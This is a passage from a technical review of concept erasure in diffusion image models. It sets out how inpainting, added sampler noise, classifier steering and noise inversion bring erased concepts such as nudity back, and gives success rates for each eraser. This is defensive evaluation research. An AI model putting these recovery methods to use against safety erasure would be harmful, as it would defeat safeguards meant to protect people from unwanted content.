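*STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) separates the search for attacks from the erasure. It first uses adversarial training to collect inputs that revive the concept, then erases the concept in a single round of fine-tuning, with an anchor concept in the objective to limit damage to the model. *SuMa* (2025) reports that STEREO resists CCE, an attack that still works against AdvUnlearn, but at the expense of image quality.

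*SuMa* is designed to cover more inputs at once. It builds a subspace (all combinations of a few directions) that captures the concept, and maps it onto a subspace for a similar concept. In one example, a garbage truck becomes a semi-trailer truck. Attacks succeed against *SuMa* about as often as against STEREO.

*AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a single word may represent a concept poorly. It compared a model's noise predictions before and after ESD had erased "nudity". The predictions changed a lot for one close synonym but little for three more loosely related words. The method therefore replaces the word in ESD's target with an optimised vector, which should lie near the centre of the whole group of related expressions. It fine-tunes the denoising network and holds back the part of the quality-preserving update that would undo the erasure.

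With the new target, UnlearnDiffAtk's success on nudity fell from 76.05% to 26.06% for ESD and from 64.79% to 5.63% for AdvUnlearn. Zhang and colleagues reported the 64.79% figure for the version of AdvUnlearn that trains the denoising network. Their preferred version scored 21.13%, so the new target still improves on the best published AdvUnlearn, but by much less than the drop from 64.79%. AEGIS shows that adversarial training can work well in the denoising network, but its erasure loss still compares predictions under one text vector with predictions under another.

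### How the defences score against text attacks

Xiang and colleagues ran the same text attacks on older and newer erasure methods. The table shows the success rates, in per cent, of UnlearnDiffAtk, which optimises words, and CCE, which learns an embedding.

| Eraser | Nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk | Nudity, CCE | Van Gogh, UnlearnDiffAtk | Van Gogh, CCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 76.05 | 74.65 | 32 | 8 |
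| MACE | 81.69 | 50.00 | 56 | 26 |
| RECE | 63.38 | 66.90 | 64 | 40 |
| AdvUnlearn | 23.24 | 76.76 | 2 | 44 |
| STEREO | 25.35 | 16.90 | 0 | 4 |

AdvUnlearn and STEREO resist optimised words far better than the early methods do. RECE improves much less. On nudity, optimised words succeed somewhat less often against RECE than against UCE (63.38% vs 78.87%), but CCE succeeds more often (66.90% vs 49.30%). For Van Gogh, RECE is weaker than ESD against both attacks. This may be partly because Gong and colleagues' standard settings use only one round of search for artistic styles.

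In the AdvUnlearn row, UnlearnDiffAtk almost never recovers Van Gogh's style, while CCE does so 44% of the time, the highest CCE figure among the eight erasers that Xiang and colleagues tested on this style. ESD, which involves no adversarial training, holds CCE to 8%. A plausible explanation is that AdvUnlearn leaves the denoising network unchanged, so an embedding that gets past the text encoder reaches the original network, whereas with ESD it reaches an altered one. However, nobody has isolated this cause, and on nudity AdvUnlearn and ESD do about equally badly against CCE.

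The measured success rate also depends on who runs the attack, so a low rate may reflect a weak attack as well as a strong defence. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, CCE succeeded against AdvUnlearn 39.44% of the time on nudity and 28% on Van Gogh. Xiang and colleagues got 76.76% and 44%.

A model can also resist text attacks because it has become worse at generating images in general. SalUn does not train on adversarial prompts, yet CCE recovered nudity from it only 2.82% of the time. Zhang and colleagues measured an FID of 33.62 for a SalUn model with nudity erased, about twice the original model's. The resistance does not extend to every concept, since CCE succeeded against SalUn 58% of the time for tench, a kind of fish.

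### The attacker moves last

Weng and colleagues tested *Receler* alongside ESD and UCE. The figures are concept reproduction rates in per cent, averaged over their ten categories. The adversarial prompts come from Ring-A-Bell. They learned the surrogate embeddings on the original model and the white-box embeddings on the erased model.

| Eraser | Plain prompts | Adversarial prompts | Surrogate embeddings | White-box embeddings |
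|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 26.5 | 66.7 | 41.2 | 91.1 |
| UCE | 18.5 | 36.9 | 35.7 | 90.4 |
| Receler | 15.0 | 14.8 | 12.4 | 56.0 |

*Receler*'s adversarial training clearly helps. Adversarial prompts bring back erased concepts no more often than plain prompts do, and surrogate embeddings bring them back slightly less often. White-box embeddings nearly quadruple the rate at which concepts return, even though the training also searched among learned vectors.

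A likely reason is that the defender's vectors are fitted to a model that is still changing during training, while an attacker with the weights starts once the model is finished and can fit an embedding to exactly the weaknesses that remain. Surrogate embeddings lack this advantage because the attacker prepares them on a different model, but even a crude change can make them stronger. When Weng and colleagues added slight random noise to the example pictures before learning surrogate embeddings, ESD's rate rose from 41.2% to 74.0%, while *Receler*'s rose only to 15.1%.

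*Receler*'s averages combine very different results for different categories. Dogs appeared in 2% of images with both plain and adversarial prompts, so a tester who tried only prompts would have judged that erasure a success. With white-box embeddings, dogs appeared in 92% of images, while birds rose to only 18%, from 2.7% with plain prompts. Cars appeared in 50.7% of images even with plain prompts, and in 78.9% with adversarial ones.

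### What the search leaves out

The training objective above applies the defender's loss to the texts in S, but in practice only to those that the search finds, so a more thorough search gives more protection. When Zhang and colleagues replaced AdvUnlearn's search with a quicker and cruder one, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate rose from 21.13% to 28.87%. A low attack success rate after such training means that another search, using one tester's method, also found few successful attacks among similar inputs. It doesn't prove that there are none among those inputs, and it is even weaker evidence about other inputs. *Erased but Not Forgotten*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that a trigger word secretly linked to a concept before erasure can still bring the concept back afterwards.

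This protection still matters on a website that accepts only typed prompts. Outsiders could use Ring-A-Bell there, and *Receler*'s 14.8% is much better than ESD's 66.7%.

But a larger S is still a set of texts. The defender can add synonyms, nonsense strings and learned vectors, but training draws the starting noise at random and searches only over the text. Xiang and colleagues instead chose the noise and left the prompt empty, and they recovered erased concepts from AdvUnlearn and STEREO far more often than UnlearnDiffAtk had.

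## Probing erased models with image context, altered trajectories and classifiers

An attacker can also leave the prompt alone and interfere with the image while it forms. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tested this with five probes, most of which keep the erased concept's name in the prompt. They gave erased models part of a picture, a half-finished latent or extra noise, and checked whether the concept came back. The team included Rohit Gandikota, who also led the ESD and UCE papers, and Minh Pham, who led the study that got around seven erasers with learned embeddings.

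### Two things an eraser might do

Lu and colleagues propose two explanations of how erasure works. In guidance-based avoidance, the eraser interferes with the process that steers an image towards the prompt, so a prompt for a church produces something else. In destruction-based removal, the eraser lowers the model's unconditional likelihood of producing a church, possibly to zero, and leaves the guidance unchanged.

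Avoidance roughly corresponds to changing the second term of the earlier decomposition, ∇ log p(c|x), and removal to changing the first, ∇ log p(x). An eraser can do some of each.

The avoidance and removal models predict different results when there is no prompt. Under avoidance, churches should appear among unconditional images as often as they did before the erasure, while under removal they should appear less often or never.

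Avoidance and removal also differ if somebody alters the trajectory so that the latent resembles a noisy church. Under avoidance, p(x) still gives churches their old probability, so the first term should pull the latent towards a finished church. Under removal, p(x) now gives churches a low probability, so the latent should drift towards something else.

Avoidance makes a less definite prediction if the word "church" stays in the prompt while the trajectory changes. The first term pulls towards the church, but the prompt may push away from it, which is the effect ESD trains for. Producing a church is then harder for an attacker than it would be with an empty prompt. But if the erasure is incomplete, the word may keep some of its old pull and help the attacker. A result obtained with the name in the prompt doesn't show which of these happened, so it can't replace a test with an empty prompt.

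UCE comes closest to such a test here because Lu and colleagues used it with an empty replacement concept, which should leave the erased word with little effect in either direction.

### The models and the scoring

The study used Stable Diffusion 1.4, thirteen concepts and seven erasers, and generated more than 100,000 images. Ten of the concepts are objects: English springer spaniels, airliners, garbage trucks, parachutes, cassette players, chainsaws, tench, French horns, golf balls and churches. The other three are the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol.

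Five of the erasers are ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE, RECE and STEREO. The sixth, Gradient Ascent, reverses ordinary training. It uses 500 pictures of the concept, with their prompts, to adjust the weights so that the network gets worse at predicting the noise in the pictures. Training lasts only 60 steps, or 10 for spaniels and garbage trucks, because a long run damages the whole model.

The seventh, Task Vector, first fine-tunes a copy of the model on 500 images of the concept. It then moves the original weights θ in the opposite direction:

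θ_erased = θ − 1.75 · (θ_tuned − θ)

The study counted an erased object as present in an image if it was an image classifier's top label, and all percentages below are averages over objects. It scored styles with CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text. To check for side effects, the study also generated ten images of each of the other twelve concepts with each erased model.

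With plain prompts, no eraser let the erased object through in more than 4.4% of images.

### Filling a hole in a picture

For the inpainting probe, Lu and colleagues took the original model's picture of the erased concept and covered a central square with white. The erased model then filled in the square, using the original prompt. The square was 225 by 225 pixels in a 512 by 512 image, so about 81% of the picture still came from the original model.

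The classifier found the object in 77.7% of the original model's completed pictures. For the erased models, the rate ranged from 61.7% for Gradient Ascent to 69.1% for UCE and ESD-x. It was 63.8% for STEREO, which never produced the object with plain prompts. Taken at face value, these rates mean that every erasure method failed this probe badly.

But if the classifier received the whole picture, it may have recognised an object such as a church from the part that the erased model did not draw. The researchers calculated CLIP scores on the filled square alone because the surroundings would have inflated them, and they mention doing so only for CLIP.

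The CLIP scores suggest that some erased models filled the hole with something that matched the concept much less well than the original model's fill did, a difference that barely shows in the classifier's percentages. The original model's filled squares score 29.5, while ESD-u's score 23.9, UCE's 26.9 and STEREO's 22.7, the lowest of all. On the classifier's measure, ESD-u and UCE differ by only 0.6 percentage points.

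The original model gives an upper reference point for this probe, but there is no baseline. A useful one would be the classifier's accuracy on the same pictures with the white square still in place. If that were 60%, STEREO's 63.8% would show almost no recovery, but if it were 20%, the same score would show a lot. The CLIP scores also need a baseline, because a patch of sky or stone may match "church" slightly even if it contains no part of one.

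Lu and colleagues cite Task Vector as a method that resists adversarial text but still inpaints recognisable erased objects. Its inpainted squares score 25.9, compared with 23.1 for its pictures from plain prompts. This difference is consistent with their claim, but it is about as large as the typical spread between images, and it compares squares with whole pictures.

### Finishing a picture that another model began

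The diffusion completion probe gives the erased model a latent instead of visible pixels. The original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the erased model runs the rest with the original prompt. The erased model therefore starts with whatever the original model settled about the image in those first steps.

That contribution can matter even if the latent looks like static. Suppose a_t is 0.04 at the handover. The clean latent then has a weight of √0.04 = 0.2 in the mixture, and the noise has a weight of √0.96, or about 0.98. A viewer would probably recognise nothing, but the denoising network was trained on mixtures like this, and a faint arrangement of a tower beside a long roof can affect all its later predictions.

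UCE completed the picture as the erased object 42.7% of the time when the original model had run the first 5 steps, and 62.1% when it had run the first 10. The rates were 37.8% and 54.8% for ESD-x, 36.5% and 45.4% for RECE, and 32.5% and 36.9% for ESD-u. RECE's result surprised the researchers because UnlearnDiffAtk's optimised prompts had succeeded against it only 7.2% of the time.

The other three resisted much better after 5 steps, with 1.1% for Gradient Ascent, 2.4% for Task Vector and 3.2% for STEREO. With 10 steps, Gradient Ascent and Task Vector rose only to 3.2% and 6.1%, but STEREO rose to 21.2%. A test limited to 5 steps would therefore have made STEREO look as resistant as the other two.

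These low scores also work as a control, though the study did not design them as one. All seven erasers received latents made the same way, so if the first 5 steps had been enough to produce a garbage truck, every model would have finished one. Gradient Ascent's models mostly did not, so the model that completes the picture must also contribute something.

Damage to general ability might explain part of the difference, since Gradient Ascent's models drew unrelated objects recognisably in 52.2% of images, against 75.0% for UCE's. But a loss of about a third is far too small to account for a fall from 42.7% to 1.1%.

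It's harder to tell whether the contribution was specific to the erased object. As with learned embeddings, a general ability to draw buildings may be enough to turn a church's outline into a picture of a church. Comparing against the original model can't test this, because that model can draw churches. A fairer comparison would give the same latents to a model trained on buildings but never on churches.

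### More noise along the way

The third probe changes the sampler and nothing else. The erased model starts from ordinary random noise with the original prompt, but the program adds fresh noise at each step. In the notation used earlier, Lu and colleagues replace the DDIM step with

z_s = √a_s · ẑ_0 + √|1 − a_s − ησ²| · ε + ησ · n

Here n is fresh random noise, σ is its usual size at that step, and η (unrelated to ESD's η) controls how much of it the sampler adds. At η = 0 this is the deterministic sampler. At η = 1 the fresh noise replaces an equal amount of the predicted noise, so the total noise stays at the level the network was trained to handle.

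The probe uses values of η up to 1.85. If ε and n behave like independent noise, and the quantity inside the bars is positive, the total variance is 1 − a_s + η(η − 1)σ², which exceeds the expected 1 − a_s whenever η is above 1. For example, with 1 − a_s = 0.36, σ² = 0.1 and η = 1.5, the latent has a noise variance of 0.435 instead of 0.36. The bars keep the square root real when η is large enough to make the quantity inside them negative.

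With the probe, the erased object appeared in 27.7% of ESD-u's pictures, 30.7% of ESD-x's and 21.9% of UCE's. The probe uses no example pictures, optimised text or second image generator. In one illustration, it got models to generate churches again where both UnlearnDiffAtk and learned embeddings had failed.

However, the probe selects from many tries. For each prompt, the program combined six values of η with four further scalings of the noise to make 24 images, then kept the one that CLIP rated the best match for the concept. CLIP does not generate the images, but picking the best of many raises the score by itself. ESD-u showed the erased object in 1.0% of images from plain prompts. If each of 24 tries had an independent 1% chance, at least one would succeed for 1 − 0.99²⁴, or 21%, of the prompts. For UCE, which showed the object in 4.4% of images, the same calculation gives 66%. This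 is far above the 21.9% that the probe reached, so the tries cannot have been independent with equal chances. Some objects probably returned easily and others hardly at all. The calculation therefore cannot be used to correct the score, but it shows how large the effect of selection could be.

Ordinary random samplers make a better comparison. DDIM with η = 1 produced the erased object 13.8% of the time for ESD-u, 20.6% for ESD-x and 18.3% for UCE, and DDPM, an older random sampler, gave similar figures. The rates with extra noise were higher by about 14 points for ESD-u, 10 for ESD-x and less than 4 for UCE, but these differences measure the effect of the noise only if the ordinary samplers also had 24 tries per prompt. If the ordinary samplers' figures are for single images, they are arguably the more worrying result, because a user could undo part of the erasure by choosing a common sampler.

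Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof that adding noise gives the concept a nonzero probability of returning. They assume that the erased model's predictions still contain weak signals of the concept at some latents. They then use a theorem about random processes to show that a noisy trajectory can get near those latents, even if a deterministic one cannot.

The measured frequencies are better evidence than the proof, which assumes that the model has kept something of the concept. That is most of what a sceptic would dispute. The proof also shows only that the probability is "strictly positive", which is a very weak result. Gaussian noise gives some probability to every region of the latent space, so even a network with random weights could produce a church by chance, though perhaps only once in more tries than anybody could make.

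### Steering with a classifier

For the fourth probe, Lu and colleagues trained a small classifier directly on noisy latents. Given a latent z_t and the step number t, it outputs f, the estimated probability that the latent contains the erased concept. At each step, the program moves the latent in the direction that raises this probability fastest:

z_t ← z_t + s · σ_t · ∇ log f(z_t, t)

The number s sets the steering strength, and σ_t scales it to the current noise level. Steering this way is the same as reducing the classifier's usual training loss, binary cross-entropy, with the label "concept present".

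∇ log f estimates ∇ log p(c|x), the second term of the decomposition, from outside the erased model. This lets the probe test the two models of erasure quite directly. If an eraser damaged only the guidance, replacing it with a classifier's guidance should bring the concept back, but if the eraser lowered p(x) for churches, the classifier's gradient would have to counteract the first term.

The researchers report that the image-context and noise probes recovered concepts using the original prompt. They do not specify the prompt for the classifier probe, so its result can't count as prompt-free either.

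An unsigned online summary of *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* gives the scores for each eraser except ESD-u, and its figures match the paper's tables where the two overlap. The classifier brought back the erased object in 47.8% of images for ESD-x, 45.6% for UCE, 33.3% for RECE and 30.2% for Task Vector, but only 5.8% for STEREO and 3.7% for Gradient Ascent. Combining the classifier with the extra noise raised the rate to 73.3% for ESD-x and 75.6% for UCE.

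The classifier may contribute some of the concept. It learned from examples to distinguish latents of churches from other latents, and it supplies a direction for every number in the latent at every step, whereas a learned embedding adds only a few hundred numbers in total. The program also searched 24 steering strengths, so selecting among them may again have raised the scores.

Two facts reduce this concern. A different network, which works on finished pixels, scored the results, so steering that only raised the latent classifier's score would not automatically have counted as success. Gradient Ascent's models also received the same kind of steering and rarely produced the object, which shows that the classifier could not produce it on its own. But neither fact shows that the erased model contributed anything specific to the object. Steering a model towards an object it had never learned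 would help to test that.

### What appears in place of the concept

The last probe, dynamic concept tracing, tracks how a model's images change as a concept is erased, without trying to recover the concept. Lu and colleagues prompted models at successive stages of erasure with the concept's name, adding no outside guidance, and followed how the images moved through CLIP's embedding space, where similar images lie close together.

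Gradient Ascent and Task Vector degraded the concept gradually, and the pictures ended up showing something similar. ESD-x and ESD-u replaced the concept more abruptly with varied pictures that resembled the model's unconditional output.

This pattern fits the two proposed models. If guidance still works but churches have become unlikely, the word "church" should produce the closest thing that the model still draws well. If the eraser has redirected the guidance, the word should produce varied, unrelated pictures. But a model could also produce such pictures if its guidance no longer worked and churches had become unlikely too. The tracing result for ESD is therefore good evidence that guidance changed, but much weaker evidence that p(x) did not.

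Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also remove related styles such as Edvard Munch's, and say that current methods cannot control this. Destructive methods tend to affect related concepts more.

### How the seven erasers compare

The table gives the percentage of images in which the classifier found the erased object. The last column shows how often it recognised unrelated objects that the same models drew from plain prompts, and higher is better there. The noise scores for the first four erasers and all the classifier scores come from the online summary.

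| Eraser | Plain prompt | Inpainting | Completion, 5 steps | Completion, 10 steps | Added noise | Classifier | Classifier and noise | Unrelated objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Ascent | 0.6 | 61.7 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 52.2 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 63.8 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 5.8 | 20.3 | 52.8 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 66.8 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 30.2 | 35.1 | 60.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 68.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 33.3 | 36.7 | 71.7 |
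| ESD-u | 1.0 | 68.5 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 | not given | not given | 70.4 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 69.1 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 47.8 | 73.3 | 71.3 |
| UCE | 4.4 | 69.1 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 45.6 | 75.6 | 75.0 |

UCE and ESD-x are the clearest cases of avoidance. Half-finished latents, random noise and a classifier contribute such different things that it's unlikely each separately supplied the missing object. A simpler explanation is that the models kept much of what they need to draw it.

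Task Vector is harder to categorise. The concept stayed erased when Task Vector had to finish denoising another model's latents, and learned embeddings succeeded against it only 6.2% of the time, yet the classifier brought erased objects back in 30.2% of images. Lu and colleagues accept that their division is not absolute, and name Task Vector, STEREO and MACE as methods that respond differently to image context than to optimised attacks.

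Gradient Ascent resisted every probe except inpainting, whose score is the most doubtful. But the three most resistant methods in the table also draw unrelated objects worst. The project page for an earlier version of *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* describes this as a trade-off between robustness and the quality of unrelated images. With only seven erasure methods, it is hard to say how much of the resistance comes from removing the concept and how much from damaging the rest of the model.

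Gradient Ascent's result also makes it harder to predict an eraser's effect from its loss. Its training pictures are paired with prompts, as ESD's latents are, so training with captions does not by itself confine an erasure to the guidance.

None of the five probes measures the unconditional likelihood, on which the two models differ. Measuring it directly, by running each model with an empty prompt and counting the churches, would take a very large sample. If churches made up one in a thousand unconditional images, a sample of 50,000 would contain about 50 before erasure and 25 after an erasure that halved their share. A sample of 1,000 would contain about one church either way, which is too few to show the change.

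## Two studies that start erased models from recovered noise

Checking whether an erased model can generate a church at all takes less work than counting churches among its unconditional images. A tester runs the sampler backwards on a picture of a church to get a starting noise, z_T, and sees whether the erased model turns that noise back into a church. This doesn't measure how often churches appear by chance, but it applies to an attacker who can choose z_T.

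### A picture, its caption and the noise behind it

*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues, CVPR 2025) defines an image as forgotten if the model can no longer generate it "with a reasonable likelihood", and a concept as forgotten if this is true of every image of the concept. The paper counts an image as remembered whether the model saw it in training or can generate it by generalising. A model that assembles a church from its general knowledge of towers and stone walls therefore still remembers churches. The tests with learned embeddings left open whether such a model should count as knowing the concept, and the paper decides this by definition.

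They hypothesize that a properly erased model has no starting noise that is likely and also leads to a high-quality picture of the concept. To test this, they used nine erasers (ESD, UCE, FMN, AC, SPM, SalUn, Scissorhands, EraseDiff and AdvUnlearn) and six concepts (churches, parachutes, tench, garbage trucks, Van Gogh's style and nudity). They tested each eraser only on concepts that its developers had erased, so UCE appears only for Van Gogh and nudity, and AC only for Van Gogh.

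The encoder compresses a picture of the concept into a clean latent, z_0. An inversion method called Renoise then works back to z_T using the erased model's predictions. At each step, it refines its estimate several times, which reduces the approximation error of standard DDIM inversion. The erased model then generates a picture from the recovered z_T, and the researchers compare this copy with the original.

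Rusanovsky and colleagues used each picture's caption as the prompt to guide the inversion, and they describe their analysis as one in which the tester has both the erased text and the picture. Because the inversion runs on the erased model with that caption, the recovered noise already compensates for the caption's effect on the model. A good copy therefore shows that the caption doesn't stop the erased model from drawing the picture, but it doesn't show what the model would do without any text.

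### Copies as good as the original model's

The study measures the quality of the copies by their peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, in decibels. Higher is better, and each 10-decibel increase means the mean squared error is ten times smaller. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a PSNR of 25 means a typical error of about 0.056 per pixel. Every eraser's average PSNR was above 25 for every concept tested.

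*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024), an earlier version of the same paper, also gives results for the unerased Stable Diffusion 1.4 in its appendix. The table shows the range across the erased models, with the unerased model's figure in brackets. The detection rate is the share of copies in which a classifier found the concept. The last column shows how unusual the recovered noise is, using a measure explained below.

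| Concept | PSNR, decibels | Detection rate, % | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churches | 28.71–28.76 (28.71) | 96 (96) | 1.78–2.17 (2.06) |
| Parachutes | 32.33–32.50 (32.47) | 94–98 (96) | 1.77–2.43 (2.17) |
| Tench | 31.41 (31.41) | 76–78 (78) | 0.42–1.03 (0.52) |
| Garbage trucks | 28.93–29.01 (28.97) | 80–86 (82) | 1.05–1.98 (1.98) |
| Van Gogh | 27.27–27.61 (27.61) | 88 (88) | 1.18–1.77 (1.76) |
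| Nudity | 34.05–34.32 (34.21) | 100 (100) | 0.54–1.45 (1.37) |

By this test, erasure had no visible effect. Most of the erased models copied churches very slightly better than the unerased model did.

The figures are suspiciously alike. Seven erasers that change different weights in different ways all produce models that copy tench images at a PSNR of 31.41 decibels, the same as the original model to two decimal places. If the copies depended much on what each model had retained about tench, some variation would be likely. A simpler explanation is that the inversion could be reversed almost perfectly in every model, so most of the remaining error came from the encoder and decoder, which erasers normally leave alone. In that case, PSNR measures how well the inversion worked and is weak evidence of what the denoising network has kept.

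The researchers repeated the nudity test on five erased models with null-text inversion, a weaker inversion method, and found some differences. Copies from four of the models still scored between 28.9 and 30.2 decibels, and the concept was detected in 97–99% of them. Copies from the fifth, SalUn, scored 27.0 decibels, and the concept was detected in 86%. SalUn's models also draw ordinary pictures worse than most, so its lower scores could reflect either general damage or better erasure.

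### When is a starting noise likely?

A good copy would matter less if it needed a bizarre starting noise. Generation normally starts from independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so the researchers calculated how probable each recovered z_T is under that distribution. They report the negative logarithm of the probability density:

NLL(z_T) = (k/2) · log 2π + ½ · Σ z_i²

Here k is the number of entries in the latent, 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384, and the sum runs over all of them. The first term is fixed at about 15,056. For ordinary random starting noise, the second term averages k/2, or 8,192, so the NLL averages about 23,250, with a standard deviation of about 91.

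A lower NLL means a higher density, but lower isn't better. A latent made entirely of zeros has the lowest possible NLL, and the model draws a poor picture from it because it almost never met anything like it in training. Rusanovsky and colleagues therefore compare whole sets of recovered noises with ordinary noise. Let E be the set of pictures of the erased concept, R a reference set of everyday photographs without it, and N ordinary random noise. Their relative distance is

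d = EMD(E, N) / EMD(R, N)

EMD, the earth mover's distance, measures the work needed to reshape one distribution into another, and here it compares the distributions of NLL values. A d near 1 means the noises behind pictures of churches are about as unusual as those behind everyday photographs. A successful eraser should raise d by making the church noises much more unusual than the others.

The highest value Rusanovsky and colleagues report for this test is 2.49, for ESD and parachutes. The published distances appear to be squared, because some are in the millions while the NLL values used to compute them are around 24,000. If so, the unsquared distance for ESD and parachutes would be about 1.6.

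The unerased model's score is a better baseline than 1. In the 2024 version, the unerased model scores 2.17 for parachutes and ESD scores 2.43, so most of ESD's high score is not due to erasure. The unerased model scores 0.52 for tench, so a low score there can't be attributed to erasure, although Rusanovsky and colleagues suggest that a score below 1 is a sign that something is wrong with the model.

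Calling these noises "likely" is also an overstatement. For the model from which EraseDiff removed nudity, the average NLL was 24,400 for the erased pictures and 24,900 for the reference photographs. The first figure is about twelve standard deviations above the average for random noise. EraseDiff is an extreme case, but for churches and ESD the typical gap from the random-noise average is still about 590, or more than six standard deviations. A program that draws its noise at random would almost never produce most of these latents. The gaps are similar for everyday photographs and for the unerased model, so they probably come from the inversion. The study shows that the noises behind erased concepts are about as unusual as other recovered noises, but this doesn't establish that a user might come across them by chance.

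The NLL also can't show whether a trace of the picture remains in the noise, because it depends on a latent only through Σ z_i², the square of its length. A latent of pure static and a latent with a faint outline of a church get the same score if they have the same length.

Rusanovsky and colleagues consider the objection that inversion may be too powerful for this analysis. They cut a picture of a church into small patches, shuffled them, and inverted the scrambled picture on a model with churches erased. The reconstruction was poor, at 15 decibels, and the noise had an NLL of 23,890, against 23,050 for the intact church. They take this as a sign that the analysis behaves sensibly, since the scrambled picture, which no model would be expected to have learned, scored worse.

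But the copy still kept some of the church. When the researchers put its patches back in order, its CLIP match with the word "church" was only about 10% lower than the original's, although a classifier's probability for "church" fell from 0.99 to roughly 0.0001. The check also used a single picture, and the outcome depends on how the tester tunes the inversion. In another check, refining each step more made the NLL drop sharply and cut the PSNR of a church's copy from 26.3 to 16.9. An untrained network is a much harder control, and Xiang and colleagues later found that inversion can produce recognisable copies even with one.

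### Many noises for one picture

A defender might respond by finding the noise that produces a forbidden picture and training the model to draw something else from it. Rusanovsky and colleagues tested whether each picture has only one such noise. The decoder can turn different clean latents into nearly the same pixels, so they looked for several latents per picture. They started from unrelated photographs, searched from each for a latent that decodes to the target picture, and inverted that latent to recover a starting noise. For each of five pictures per concept, they found at least ten separate starting noises.

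These noises are far apart, with average cosine distances from about 0.6 for churches and Van Gogh to 0.8 for parachutes. Cosine distance is 0 for two latents that point in the same direction and about 1 for two random draws. The copies were less accurate than before (about 23 decibels for churches, down from 28.7), but the classifier still found a church in 86–94% of them.

A defender who blocks one recovered noise still leaves the others, since each concept has countless pictures and each picture has many noises. Adversarial training on text already has trouble covering its search space, and a search over starting noises would have to cover 16,384 numbers. The researchers conclude that erasing a concept completely may be intractable. They also ask whether redirecting all these noises would be enough, or even necessary, for the model to forget the concept.

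It's less clear that the many noises show what an erased model retains. The unerased model's noises are about as far apart, at 0.63 for churches compared with 0.62 for most of the erased models. And because the search gets its variety from the decoder, it would probably find several noises for any picture the inversion can copy, whatever it shows.

ESD is a partial exception to the general lack of effect. In this second test, its relative distance was 4.47 for churches and 6.57 for Van Gogh, compared with 2.94 and 4.89 for the unerased model. These are the study's clearest signs that an eraser made the noises behind a concept more unusual. The noises were still usable, since the classifier found churches in 86% of ESD's copies and Van Gogh's style in 90%.

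### M-ErasureBench's four prompts

*M-ErasureBench*, which appeared at the WACV computer-vision conference in 2026, varies the text that accompanies the recovered noise. Weng and colleagues tested ESD, UCE and Receler on airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. They used the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate 150 pictures of each class, 1,500 in all, and recovered the noise with standard DDIM inversion. Because the original model made these pictures, the 96.1% baseline for plain prompts is a rough ceiling for any recovery.

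The four prompts give increasing amounts of information about the picture. The empty prompt gives none, "image" could describe any picture, "object" refers to the thing in the foreground without identifying it, and the last is the erased concept's name. The design allows different prompts for inversion and generation, but the paper lists only one per condition, so it presumably used the same prompt for both.

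Weng and colleagues ran each condition with two kinds of access. In the white-box setting, the erased model carries out both the inversion and the generation. In the surrogate setting, the original model carries out the inversion, and the erased model generates from the resulting noise. The paper calls this surrogate setting black-box access, but their conference poster calls it gray-box, which fits better because an attacker has to know which model the defender started from and be able to set z_T in the erased one.

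The table gives the concept reproduction rates in per cent, averaged over the ten classes.

| Access and eraser | Empty prompt | "image" | "object" | Concept's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, ESD | 92.9 | 70.7 | 55.7 | 57.5 |
| White-box, UCE | 94.9 | 74.7 | 47.9 | 91.2 |
| White-box, Receler | 94.4 | 77.3 | 56.9 | 59.7 |
| Surrogate, ESD | 57.3 | 40.7 | 53.1 | 39.5 |
| Surrogate, UCE | 95.2 | 58.9 | 36.9 | 34.7 |
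| Surrogate, Receler | 79.0 | 44.8 | 54.4 | 28.0 |

With white-box access, an empty prompt and recovered noise, all three erased models produced the concept almost as often as it appeared in the source pictures. With plain prompts and random noise, ESD had produced it only 26.5% of the time, UCE 18.5% and Receler 15.0%. Receler's adversarial training worked well against optimised prompts but made no difference here. Dogs appeared in 2% of its pictures with plain prompts and in 98.7% with recovered noise and no text.

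### Why a few words lower the rate

Naming the concept lowered the reproduction rate in every case. The erasure may not be the reason, because "image" and "object" also lowered the rate, and no eraser had targeted those words. With white-box access, ESD reproduced the concept slightly less often when prompted with "object" than with the concept's own name.

If Weng and colleagues inverted without guidance and then generated with their weight of 7.5, much of the drop probably comes from the same mismatch as in image editing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the noise prediction at some step is 0.2 for the empty prompt and 0.3 for "object". The inversion uses 0.3, but generation uses 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.95. With an empty prompt, both use 0.2, so generation can reverse the inversion.

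The same reasoning might explain UCE's odd result. With white-box access, naming the concept lowered its rate only from 94.9% to 91.2%, while the harmless word "object" lowered it to 47.9%. If UCE has made "dog" behave almost like an empty prompt, the prediction for "dog" is also about 0.2. Guidance then has almost no difference between the two predictions to amplify, so inversion and generation agree again.

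If this explanation is right, naming the concept should lower the rate much more when the original model prepares the noise, because the word still has its full effect during inversion but almost none during generation. UCE's rate did fall much further in that setting, from 95.2% to 34.7%. The explanation is an inference, since nobody has measured the predictions directly, and it depends on what replacement UCE used for each class name.

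The gap between 92.9% and 57.5% for ESD therefore combines this mismatch with any effect of the erased word, so it doesn't measure how strongly the word suppresses the concept. Even the lowest of these rates, 28.0% for Receler, is nearly twice Receler's 15.0% rate for plain prompts, so the noise still raised the rate when the text worked against it.

### Noise prepared on the original model

White-box access makes for the stronger attack, but the surrogate setting is often better evidence about what the eraser changed.

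If an erased model recovers the noise itself, reproducing an image well from that noise may show only that the model can reverse its own recovery process. To reproduce the image from noise that the original model recovered, the erased model has to respond to that noise much as the original would.

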